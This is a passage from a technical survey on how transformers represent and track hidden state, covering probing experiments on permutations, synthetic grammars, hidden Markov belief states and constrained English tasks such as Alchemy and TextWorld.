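An event can take the implied form only if this leaves its effect unchanged. "Empty box 1 into box 3" works here because box 1 holds nothing but the key. "Put the missing object into box 1" works if exactly one object is absent. Counting absence as a location, each of the other two objects has a 4/5 chance in the long run of not being where the affected object starts, so $(4/5)^2 = 64\%$ of events qualify and the rest keep their explicit wording.

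Adding implied events is probably the most informative step, because a model can no longer rely on the last sentence that names each object. That sentence is out of date for about 64% of the objects that have changed location. The story version adds misleading mentions, such as the spare key, but it also makes the text longer. A control version with equally long filler that mentions no objects would separate the two effects.

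Each version needs about 1,000 independent test stories. If a probe decodes the final state correctly in a share $p$ of $n$ stories, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or just under one percentage point at 90% accuracy. With 100 stories it would be three points. Scoring every sentence gives more labels but not proportionally more evidence, because one mistake often carries over to the sentences that follow.

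Two scores from separate sets of 1,000 stories can differ by two points through chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. Using the same histories in both versions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a probe is right only on the template version in 40 stories and only on the varied version in 20. The difference is still two points, but its standard error is about 0.8 points.

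The five probes and five versions give a grid of 25 scores. Each score is the percentage of stories whose final state the probe decodes completely. Guessing would score 0.8%. The scores below are invented.

| Trained on | Symbols | Template | Varied | Implied | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 96 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Template | 13 | 95 | 92 | 31 | 28 |
| Varied | 12 | 94 | 93 | 35 | 33 |
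| Implied | 10 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 84 |
| Story | 9 | 88 | 88 | 86 | 86 |

The diagonal shows how each probe scores on the version it was trained on. The template probe scores 92% on varied wording, almost as high as the probe trained on it (93%), so the wording hardly matters. On implied events, the template probe scores only 31%, while the probe trained on them scores 88%. The implied-event probe also scores 90% on templates. This asymmetry suggests that the template probe had learned to read the object and box named in recent sentences, while the implied-event probe had to use information that both versions share. Testing probes only on harder versions than they were trained on would have missed this asymmetry. A second grid, with the same probes trained on static word vectors, would show how much of each score comes from the words alone.

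### Permutations and the number of layers

Some changes to a domain make it harder for reasons that mathematics can explain. Suppose five balls stand in a row and each sentence swaps two of them. Every sentence is simple, but the final position of one ball can depend on swaps throughout the text, including swaps that did not involve it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use this problem, the composition of permutations, as a hard case for transformers. (A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects.)

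A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive rounds of computation however long the text is. This limits it to problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve. Determining whether a light is on after a series of switch presses is in TC⁰, because a circuit can count all the presses at once. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of fixed depth can track the five balls through texts of every length.

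Merrill and colleagues tested this with three ways of combining symbols: addition modulo 60, a set of rules in which order matters but constant-depth circuits are enough, and the even permutations of five objects. Each has 60 elements, so the vocabulary and the number of states stay the same while the update rule changes. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every symbol, needed only one layer for all three. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on both problems where order matters, even the one that constant-depth circuits can solve. The theory therefore identifies some problems that must become hard for transformers, but it does not predict all the problems they have difficulty learning.

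The wording can also change a problem's complexity class. Kim and Schuster's box stories are not among the hardest problems in NC¹, but stories with sentences such as "Alice and Carl trade coins" are, probably because box stories usually name the object that moves, while a trade moves whatever each person has.

StateBench isolates the type of update more systematically. It starts with problems that mix swaps with assignments of new values, then derives easier versions. If $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 9, a swap can become "$a$ goes up by 5 and $b$ goes down by 5", or "$a$ becomes 9 and $b$ becomes 4". The variables pass through the same values in these three versions, but in the easiest version every update repeats the variable's starting value.

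*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that transformers trained on 8 to 256 updates did not fully learn the version with swaps, even at those lengths. They learned repeated values and direct assignments but lost accuracy on much longer texts. Models built from Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, were accurate up to 64,000 updates on everything except swaps. Four of the most capable commercial models of September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, handled repeated values and direct assignments well. Their accuracy on increments and swaps fell to chance once the text reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

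Difficulty depends partly on how much of the text affects the answer. A direct assignment makes a variable's earlier values irrelevant. With increments and swaps, changing an early value can change the final answer, and the trained models had more trouble with problems that contained more points where a change would do this. The same measurement on short Python programs found peaks at both the low and high extremes, so this kind of difficulty also occurs outside artificial tasks. Even very similar rules can differ in difficulty. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers can differ sharply in how well they handle longer strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and longer strings built from "ab" and "aabb".

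The limit on depth matters less for short stories. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers can follow any finite automaton for $n$ symbols. With 32 layers, that guarantees 64 symbols (their own figure of 107 leaves out the rounding), and with 80 layers it guarantees more than 260,000. Trained models followed a similar pattern on even permutations of five objects:

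$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the greatest length at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers. Making the network wider helped far less: in models with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven symbols. A researcher who lengthens the histories in a small model may reach this limit long before the wording becomes a problem.

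Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked at how transformers manage with so few layers. They trained models, mostly the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They considered a step-by-step method, which would update the state once per layer, but found no evidence for it. Instead, the models seemed to combine neighbouring events in parallel:

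$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4).$$

The first layer combines pairs of events, the second combines pairs of pairs, and so on, so that after $l$ layers each vector summarises the last $2^l$ events. Eight events need three layers and 100 need seven. Until the last of these layers, the vector contains a rule for how a stretch of text would rearrange the objects from any starting order, rather than their current order.

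Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar method for the rest. These models usually did less well on longer sequences. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce different methods. Li, Guo and Andreas could also push models towards the odd-or-even method by training them on that question first. The result of a stepwise test on one trained model may therefore depend on chance differences in training, and testing that model on 1,000 stories does not reduce this uncertainty. Researchers who train their own models need to train several at each step.

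With the parallel method, the state after $t$ events becomes readable at around layer $\log_2 t$, so if a history grows from 8 events to 32, the state becomes readable two layers later. A probe trained on layer 3 for the shorter histories would then fail even though the model still used the same method. Researchers should test every layer before deciding that the representation has changed.

These models were trained on the correct state after every event, so the study shows how a transformer can track state, but it doesn't show that predicting ordinary text leads a transformer to do so. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in English. Tang and colleagues tested pretrained models on English stories about boxes and found no sign that the models built up the state layer by layer.

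### Synthetic grammars and school arithmetic

The *Physics of Language Models* series trains small models from scratch on synthetic text of adjustable difficulty. For the first part, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote context-free grammars that start with one symbol and repeatedly replace each symbol with two or three others. The grammars have seven levels and produce strings of up to 729 symbols. The state at each position consists of the higher-level symbols it belongs to, which never appear in the text.

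The five main grammars have the same number of symbols at each level but differ in how ambiguous their strings are. Two others have up to 81 symbols at one level and are easier to learn, because a larger vocabulary leaves fewer possible readings of each string. Since adding vocabulary can make a domain easier, researchers need to measure difficulty as well as the property they have changed. Natural-looking text can also be easier to learn than synthetic text. A model with about 100,000 weights learned a grammar derived from real English sentences fairly well, while the hardest synthetic grammar required a model about as large as GPT-2 small, which has more than 100 million weights.

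For the easiest of the five grammars, linear probes on a GPT-2 model with a modern position encoding identified the higher-level symbols almost perfectly. For the hardest, accuracy was between 93% and 100% depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network. The probes had access to the whole string, including later symbols, because a symbol's place in the grammar is often unclear until the phrase is complete. At the end of a phrase, the vectors at that position and its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the higher-level symbols. This supports probing for the state at the full stop in an English story. But the strings do not describe a situation, so although the probes show that the model represents structure, they do not test whether it represents a world.

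In a later part of the series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used arithmetic problems about things like the number of backpacks in each classroom. Each sentence defines one quantity, often in terms of others, and the sentences come in random order. Ye and colleagues controlled the difficulty by varying the number of quantities the text defines and the number of operations the answer requires. To remove other sources of difficulty, they used simple templates and did all arithmetic modulo 23. A model still needs some knowledge from outside each problem, because it has to learn from many problems which items count as, say, classrooms. The generator also keeps the whole calculation, so a program can check every step that a model writes, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes.

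A 12-layer model trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations, 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32. None of the test problems shared a solution pattern with the training data. Depth mattered more than size. A 20-layer model solved 87.4% of the problems with 32 operations, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many weights solved 27.3%.

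Before the model wrote any of its solution, Ye and colleagues then probed which quantities it treated as necessary. The probe was correct for 95.5% of quantities in problems with 32 operations. When the researchers replaced the original question with another, the model sometimes calculated a quantity it did not need. On the longest problems, the probe had wrongly marked that quantity as necessary about three quarters of the time. This links the probe's readings to the model's mistakes, but without an intervention it does not prove that one causes the other.

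The model also represented relationships that it did not need to answer the question. Probes predicted whether one quantity depended on another with about 99% accuracy, even for quantities irrelevant to the question, compared with 83% for always answering "no". This was true whether the question came before or after the problem. The probes were slightly more flexible than ordinary linear probes because training them also adjusted the model's input embeddings a little, but the same kind of probe did much worse on an untrained network.

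Unlike a model reading a box story, the arithmetic models write down each intermediate result and can look it up later. High accuracy on 32 operations therefore does not mean that a model could carry out all 32 in its activations before writing anything.

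## Domains with hidden or uncertain state

Each of Ye and colleagues' arithmetic problems gives enough information to work out every quantity, so a probe's output can be checked against a single correct answer. Other texts leave the state uncertain, such as a box story that gives only the book's location. The best a predictor can do then is to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it as more text arrives.

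Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that in a game such as Othello, the belief state puts all its probability on one board. When the text doesn't fully determine the state, even a perfect predictor sometimes predicts the wrong one. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's output with the ideal belief state as well as with the true state.

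### Hidden Markov models and one update by hand

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. In a hidden Markov model, the reader never sees the state, only a symbol that depends on it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, use an example by Jason Eisner. A climatologist in the year 2799 wants to know the weather in Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but the only surviving record is a diary of how many ice creams Eisner ate each day. The first day is hot with probability 80%, and these are the other probabilities:

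| Weather | Next day hot | Next day cold | Eats 1 | Eats 2 | Eats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Cold | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Suppose the diary begins with a 3. The probability of a hot day with three ice creams is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability of a cold day with three is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The first day was therefore hot with probability 0.32 / 0.34, or 94%. If the next entry is a 1, the update has three steps:

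1. Move the weather on by a day. The second day is hot with probability 0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.59, and cold with probability 0.41.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance of eating one ice cream in that weather. This gives 0.59 × 0.2 = 0.119 for hot and 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.203 for cold.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The second day was hot with probability 0.119 / 0.322, or 37%.

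If the second entry had been a 2, the probability of a hot day would have stayed at the 59% from step 1, because Eisner is as likely to eat two ice creams on a cold day as on a hot one.

The same update works for any hidden Markov model. Let $\eta$ be the row of current probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and producing the symbol $x$. The new belief state is

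$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total from step 3.

The weather has only two states, but the probability of a hot day can take a new value after almost every diary entry. Predicting a process can therefore require tracking far more states than the process has.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only on next-token prediction learns to represent these beliefs. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At every step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then produces the letter of its new current state 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

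Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Before any text, the belief is at the centre. After an A, it is 85% for state A and 7.5% for each of the others, and after "AB" it is 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. The points for all possible texts form a fractal, because reading an A shrinks and distorts the whole triangle into a smaller copy near the A corner, and a B or a C does the same near the other corners. Each copy contains three smaller copies, one for each letter that could have come before, and so on.

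The transformer had four layers, 64 numbers in each activation vector and a context window of ten letters. Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the final layer's activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

This is strong evidence because the researchers had worked out the shape from theory, and the regression could hardly have created it. The regression has only 195 adjustable numbers, while there are more than 88,000 possible texts of one to ten letters. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points, but it cannot add intricate detail. The pattern also appeared gradually during training and was still clear when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the regression put every point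 near the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 has one weakness as a test. The belief can be calculated from the model's next-letter probabilities with a simple linear formula. A representation of the belief is therefore not emergent by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

The other process avoids this problem. It repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A reader who has just seen the first bit of a cycle should give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, whether the first was 0 or 1, but needs to remember the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-bit prediction. A linear map recovered the belief states from the activations of all layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the ideal ones ($R^2 = 0.95$) but not distances between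 next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

The model therefore keeps information that it does not need to predict the next token. However, no single layer was enough to recover the beliefs, and combining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs. Shai and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so their experiments show that the beliefs can be decoded from them but not that the model uses those beliefs.

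The match with the ideal beliefs is also only approximate. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The probe's error and the models' excess prediction loss fell steadily, and the fractal became sharper. In one model trained ten times longer still, the probe's error eventually rose again and seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs, so this one may have been converging to a nearby approximation.

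### How attention builds a belief

The update by hand needs the previous day's belief, but a transformer has no belief to carry forward from one token to the next within a layer. Its attention step reads all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what an attention step can do instead. It can start from the belief before any text and add a separate correction for each letter:

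$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( \pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi \right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the starting belief, and $\pi\, T^{|z_s}$ is the belief after seeing only the letter $z_s$ at position $s$. Multiplying that belief $d-s$ times by the matrix of transition probabilities, $T$, moves it forward to the present position $d$. Each correction depends on only one letter, so the model can compute them all in parallel. Simplex (2025), the research group behind much of this work, describes the result as the best belief available to a reader who can only add up contributions from individual positions.

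For Mess3, the corrections shrink at a constant rate. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a letter $n$ steps back has a weight of $(1-3x)^n$. With $x = 0.15$, the weights are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 for letters one, two and three steps back.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this calculation in single-layer transformers. The vectors that attention added for the three letters pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on the letters and fell with distance at the predicted rate. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the one formed by the ideal beliefs. The feed-forward step then changed it into approximately the right shape.

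The bending is necessary because adding corrections overstates repeated evidence. For example, when $x = 0.15$ and a process produces the current state's own letter 60% of the time, the sum gives state A a probability of 93% after a long run of As, while the correct figure is 82%. A fractal alone would be weak evidence of correct beliefs, since a weighted sum of recent letters can produce one, as the intermediate pattern shows. The 2024 experiment provides stronger evidence because the final activations had the particular shape that the full update predicts.

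The theory also predicted when a model would fail. If $x$ is more than 1/3, the process is unlikely to stay in the same state, so an A makes state A less likely one step later and more likely two steps later. The corrections then alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. As predicted, models with one attention head represented the beliefs poorly in this case, and a second head fixed the problem by supplying the negative corrections. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a visual match, though it covers only one family of processes. The formula fitted the activations less well when the letters were very informative about the state.

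### Several hidden variables, and an unknown source

Most texts have more than one hidden variable, and belief states grow very quickly with the number of variables. The world of a book, a cup and a key has 125 states, so a full belief state has 124 independent numbers. Separate beliefs about the three objects need only 12, four for each object. Separate beliefs are enough if the text never links one object's location to another's. The sentence "Omar put either the book or the cup in box 3" does link them. Separate beliefs can give the book and the cup each a 50% chance of being the one Omar moved, but they cannot represent that he moved exactly one.

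In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes in one text. Each of the 432 possible tokens stood for a combination of five symbols, one from each process, but nothing in the text revealed this. A joint belief state over all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process would vary in only 10 in total. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the activations, and the beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions. The main model's activation vectors had only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint belief state, but models with 480 gave similar results.

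The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. A reader who suspects that a token is noise should discount its evidence about all five processes at once, so keeping a separate belief about each process loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded them only later to recover the lost information. Separate probes for each variable are therefore a sensible starting point, but they can miss connections between facts that a well-trained model represents.

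A reader may also not know which process is producing the text. Simplex gives an example with 29 coins, whose chances of heads are evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. The reader sees tosses of one coin without knowing which. If it is the fair coin, the reader's first prediction of 50% is right. But after one head, the best prediction for another head is 66%, so the predictions get worse before they improve. A model that behaves this way is still using the evidence correctly, given the range of sources it was trained on.

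Poker has hidden cards as well as chance. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. A two-layer probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a linear probe. Another probe predicted the player's chance of winning with a correlation of 0.59, or about 35% of the variance explained. These results are weak evidence of a belief state, because the rank depends only on cards that appear in the text, and a probe could estimate the chance of winning from the same cards even if the model had no beliefs about the opponents' hands.

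### Planting a hidden variable in natural-looking text

Nobody can write down a hidden Markov model that produces ordinary English. In August 2026, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, found a way around this. A language model, the teacher, wrote the text, and Jerpelea added one hidden variable to it:

1. Choose eight features from a sparse autoencoder for the teacher, Gemma-2-2B. Their directions should be nearly perpendicular, and the features should not tend to be active together in ordinary text.
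2. Arrange the features in a ring. At each token, the current feature stays the same with probability 95% or changes to one of its two neighbours with probability 2.5% each, so it lasts for about 20 tokens on average.
3. Have the teacher write text while gently amplifying the current feature. This means adding the feature's direction to the teacher's activations, strongly enough to change its word choices but not enough to spoil the text.
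4. Train a new transformer, the student, on the text alone.

The text consisted of 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, or about 102 million tokens. The student had 110 million parameters and 12 layers. It had no access to the teacher or to the labels that recorded which feature was active.

To calculate the ideal beliefs, Jerpelea used an ideal observer, a program that has the ring's transition probabilities and can run the teacher with each of the eight features amplified. If $P_j(x)$ is the teacher's probability of writing the token $x$ next with feature $j$ amplified, the matrix for the update is

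$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = T_{ij}\, P_j(x).$$

This requires each token to depend only on the visible text and the current feature. The teacher normally stores its activations for earlier tokens, and those would have carried traces of earlier features. Jerpelea therefore recomputed these activations without amplification before each new token.

Even the ideal observer named the right feature only 76.2% of the time. Each token gives only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. If the evidence adds up across tokens, 20 tokens multiply the odds in favour of the right feature by only about 3 to 7.

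Jerpelea trained linear probes on the student's activations for 4,000 documents it had not seen and tested them on another 1,000. At the best layer, the probe explained about half of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs ($R^2 = 0.49$). Its highest-scoring feature was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The probe therefore achieved about 70% of the ideal observer's advantage over chance.

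Two control students help explain this result. One trained on text from the same teacher with no features amplified. Its probe had a low $R^2$ but still identified the feature more often than chance, because all eight features also occur in ordinary language. The other trained on text with the same eight features amplified for equally long stretches, but the amplified feature could change to any of the other seven. This student had as much practice recognising the features but no ring to learn. On the ring documents, its probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%.

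Most of the original score of 0.49 therefore does not depend on knowing the ring. After enough tokens with the same feature, the words alone usually identify it. The remaining 0.08 is the evidence that the student had learned how the hidden variable changes, since knowing the ring helps it work out which feature comes next. Jerpelea checked this by testing only the tokens before the first change in each document, where knowing the neighbours should barely help. The two students' scores on these tokens were indistinguishable. This makes it unlikely that the ring student was just a better model overall, though comparing several students of each kind would be more convincing.

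#### A ring that averaging can create

Jerpelea also tested whether the student represented the eight features themselves in a ring, by averaging the activations for all tokens with the same feature. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages lay in the right order around a ring when projected onto the two directions in which they varied most.

But averaging can produce a ring even if the student has not learned one. Just after a change from feature 2 to feature 3, the activations may still contain traces of feature 2. The average for feature 3 then includes some of features 2 and 4, because one of them always comes before it. Suppose the student represents the features in eight perpendicular directions, and each average is 80% its own feature and 10% each neighbour. The averages for neighbouring features would have a cosine similarity of 0.24 and all other pairs would be close to zero, so the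 averages would form a ring only because of the order of the features in the text.

Jerpelea removed these traces by averaging only the tokens before the first change in each document. The ring disappeared from the two main directions. To look for it elsewhere, Jerpelea fitted a circle to the eight averages $\mu_i$:

$$\mu_i \approx u \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi i}{8}\right) + v \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi i}{8}\right),$$

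where $u$ and $v$ are two directions in the activations. At layer 11, the circle explained 38% of the variance among the averages. That number means little without a comparison, because a circle fitted to the features in a random order would explain 2/7 of the variance on average, or 29%.

Jerpelea therefore fitted the circle to all 2,520 possible orders of eight features around a ring. The true order explained more variance than any other, which would happen by chance about once in 2,520 tries for a single layer chosen in advance. For both control students, the true order ranked near the middle. So the ring is probably real, but it accounts for a modest part of how the student represents the features.

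It may also be a by-product of the student's beliefs. A predictor that has learned the ring should always give some extra probability to the neighbours of the most likely feature, in case the feature has just changed. Averages of such beliefs would lie on a ring even before the first change. Jerpelea treats the arrangement of the features as separate from the beliefs about them, but the experiment does not rule out that the beliefs produce the arrangement.

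The study extends research on belief states well beyond three-letter alphabets. It shows that a transformer can pick up a faint hidden variable from natural-looking text while also learning everything else it needs to predict that text. However, Jerpelea did not edit the student's activations and tested only one teacher and one set of features. The variable was also artificial, so the result does not show that the hidden variables of ordinary English lead to similar representations.

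### Searching for belief states in Gemma-2-9B

In April 2026, Levinson looked for representations of beliefs about hidden states in a model trained on ordinary text (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*). Without a simulator, there were no ideal beliefs to compare them with, so Levinson searched for the shapes they should form. Beliefs about three hidden states should fill a triangle, and beliefs about four should fill a tetrahedron.

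Levinson took the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and grouped those with related directions. Levinson then used a small neural network to try to describe each group's activity as a mixture of a few extreme patterns, which would be the corners of a shape. Levinson selected 13 groups that fitted a triangle or tetrahedron well. On a small transformer trained on five hidden processes, the same method had recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61.

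A group of features can fill a triangle without representing a belief, for example if each feature responds to a different kind of context. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either for points near the corners or for points in the interior, and two passed it for both. By the reported p-values, none of the three comparison groups made of random features passed.

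That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if random groups passed as often as the selected ones, all three random groups would fail about 23% of the time. A position in a triangle also contains two independent numbers, so it could predict better than a single feature just because it combines information from several features.

Levinson also pushed the activations towards different corners and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The highest score, 0.419, came from a group of six features whose corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. This was the only group with both a positive steering score and an advantage in prediction. But one of the random groups scored 0.358, and the judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. The top-scoring group's advantage in prediction also disappeared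 in the interior of the triangle. If the triangle represents beliefs, a mixture should be most useful there, because the interior is where the model is uncertain.

Another group, with 26 features, had a clear advantage both near the corners and in the interior, but nobody could reliably interpret its corners. The features might represent a belief about something hard to name, or they might combine several unrelated distinctions.

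Levinson calls the findings preliminary because the data don't show what the right belief would be at any point in a web page. The prediction test shows only a correlation, the steering results overlap with those of random groups, and all the results come from one layer of one model. Levinson argues that confirming these shapes are belief states requires texts in which researchers can reliably label the hidden variable.

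## Reading the state from constrained English

Levinson had no correct beliefs to compare with the shapes in Gemma-2-9B. Constrained English provides correct facts for comparison, in a language that pretrained models have already learned. Li, Nye and Andreas began this line of work in 2021 with BART and T5, which encode a text and then generate a continuation from the encoding.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) further trained BART and T5 on Alchemy instructions for beakers of coloured liquid and on transcripts of TextWorld games, then probed the models' encodings of these texts.

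### Judging facts about beakers and rooms

The probe is meant to recover what linguists call an information state, the set of all situations that fit the text so far. It is like a belief state without the probabilities. A fact is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes it true that the chest contains the key and false that it contains an apple, but leaves it unknown whether somebody has eaten the apple.

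To judge a fact, such as that the chest is open, the probe takes three steps:

1. Write the fact as a short sentence, run it through the same language model and average the vectors of its tokens. Call the result $e$.
2. Average the vectors of all the tokens that mention the chest in the story. Call the result $h$. For a relation between two things, average over the mentions of both.
3. Compute a score for each answer $c$ (true, false or unknown), and choose the highest:

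$$\text{score}_c = e^\top W_c\, h + b_c.$$

In Alchemy, $h$ comes from the eight tokens of the beaker's starting description. Each beaker has exactly one true state and nothing is unknown, so the probe applies a linear map to $h$ and picks the state whose sentence best matches the result.

The method uses one set of weights for every fact, but it depends on how the language model encodes the sentence in step 1. When Li, Nye and Andreas replaced that sentence with numbers for the beaker's position and colours, the share of beakers the probe got right fell from 75.0% to 45.7% for BART.

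The table gives entity and state exact match for the probe and its baselines.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy entities | Alchemy states | TextWorld entities | TextWorld states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Best model without pretraining | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
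| Best model with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The scores in the rows without pretraining are well below the others, so most of what the probe reads comes from pretraining on ordinary text. The Alchemy scores are still weak evidence of tracking, as Kim and Schuster's analysis of unchanged and emptied beakers showed. An error analysis by Li, Nye and Andreas supports this. BART's probe was wrong for 13.3% of the beakers that ended as they began and 44.6% of those that changed. All of its errors were predictions that the beaker was unchanged (36.8%) or empty (63.2%). Apparently, none were the kind one would expect from a system that computed a new mixture but got the amount wrong.

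The linear probe may also have missed information about the state. A full BART decoder, trained to write out the final state from the same encodings, got 53.5% of complete states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. But a decoder of that size could learn to follow the instructions itself. It scored 0% when the encoder had random weights, but that doesn't rule this out, because random weights may scramble the text too badly for the decoder to use.

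The TextWorld results are stronger, at least compared with their baselines, but the errors are a little puzzling. The probe for BART misjudged 0.04% of facts about whether something was open, 1.2% about what was inside what, and 11.8% about compass directions between rooms. The room layout was the same in every game, so the directions should have been the easiest facts to memorise. Li, Nye and Andreas suggest that the text rarely states the directions and that a reader has to infer them from a long series of moves.

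### Emptying a beaker in the activations

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the encodings affect what the models write. They used two texts with the same starting beakers, one ending with an instruction that emptied beaker 1 and the other with an instruction that emptied beaker 2. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the vectors for beaker 2's starting description with those from the second text. If the vectors represent the beakers' contents, the mixed encoding represents both beakers as empty, and the model should not write an instruction to pour from, drain or mix either one.

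With the mixed encoding, 75.4% of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. BART's figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. What the models write about a beaker therefore depends on the vectors at that beaker's description.

As with any activation patching, the copied vectors may carry something other than the state, such as a record that the latest instruction concerned beaker 2. A model that had learned not to return to a beaker right after somebody drained it would behave the same way. The experiment also tested only whether beakers were empty, which is one of the two answers the probe gave too often.

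Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, gave the same BART model a more demanding test. They built 100 test cases, each with a set of candidate next instructions, some possible in the current state and some not. BART ranked a possible instruction highest in 48% of cases. Random choice would do so in 45.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. They conclude that the model either does not capture the state or does not use it to choose the next sentence.

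The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the intervention, Li, Nye and Andreas used models trained on instructions from a fixed template, and they checked only the beakers that had just been emptied. Toshniwal and colleagues used a model trained on instructions in people's own words, and their test required an instruction to be possible given all seven beakers. The score on 100 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of 55%, so BART may use the state a little, but it clearly does not use it reliably.

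Toshniwal and colleagues then trained BART on the state itself. In one version, the model sometimes had to write a description of all the beakers instead of the next instruction. In the other, it sometimes had to write the description before the instruction. They could read the state without a probe by prompting the model to begin a description and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the 210 possible states of each beaker.

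| Training | Beakers correct | Complete states correct | Possible instruction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next instruction only | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48% |
| State or next instruction | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| State, then next instruction | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

BART can therefore learn to track the beakers and use that information, so neither the architecture nor the language explains its failure. It did not learn to do this from predicting the next instruction in a few thousand texts. The approach requires labels during training, so it cannot show what a model learns from text alone.

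### Joining a name to its attributes

The Alchemy probe relies on knowing in advance which eight tokens describe each beaker. In a story about two people, a job or a country may appear far from the name it belongs to. Knowing which words appear is not enough to determine the facts either, because swapping the countries in "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." changes where both people live while using the same words. Training a separate probe for every possible fact would be impractical, since 50 names and 50 countries already make 2,500 possible facts about where someone lives.

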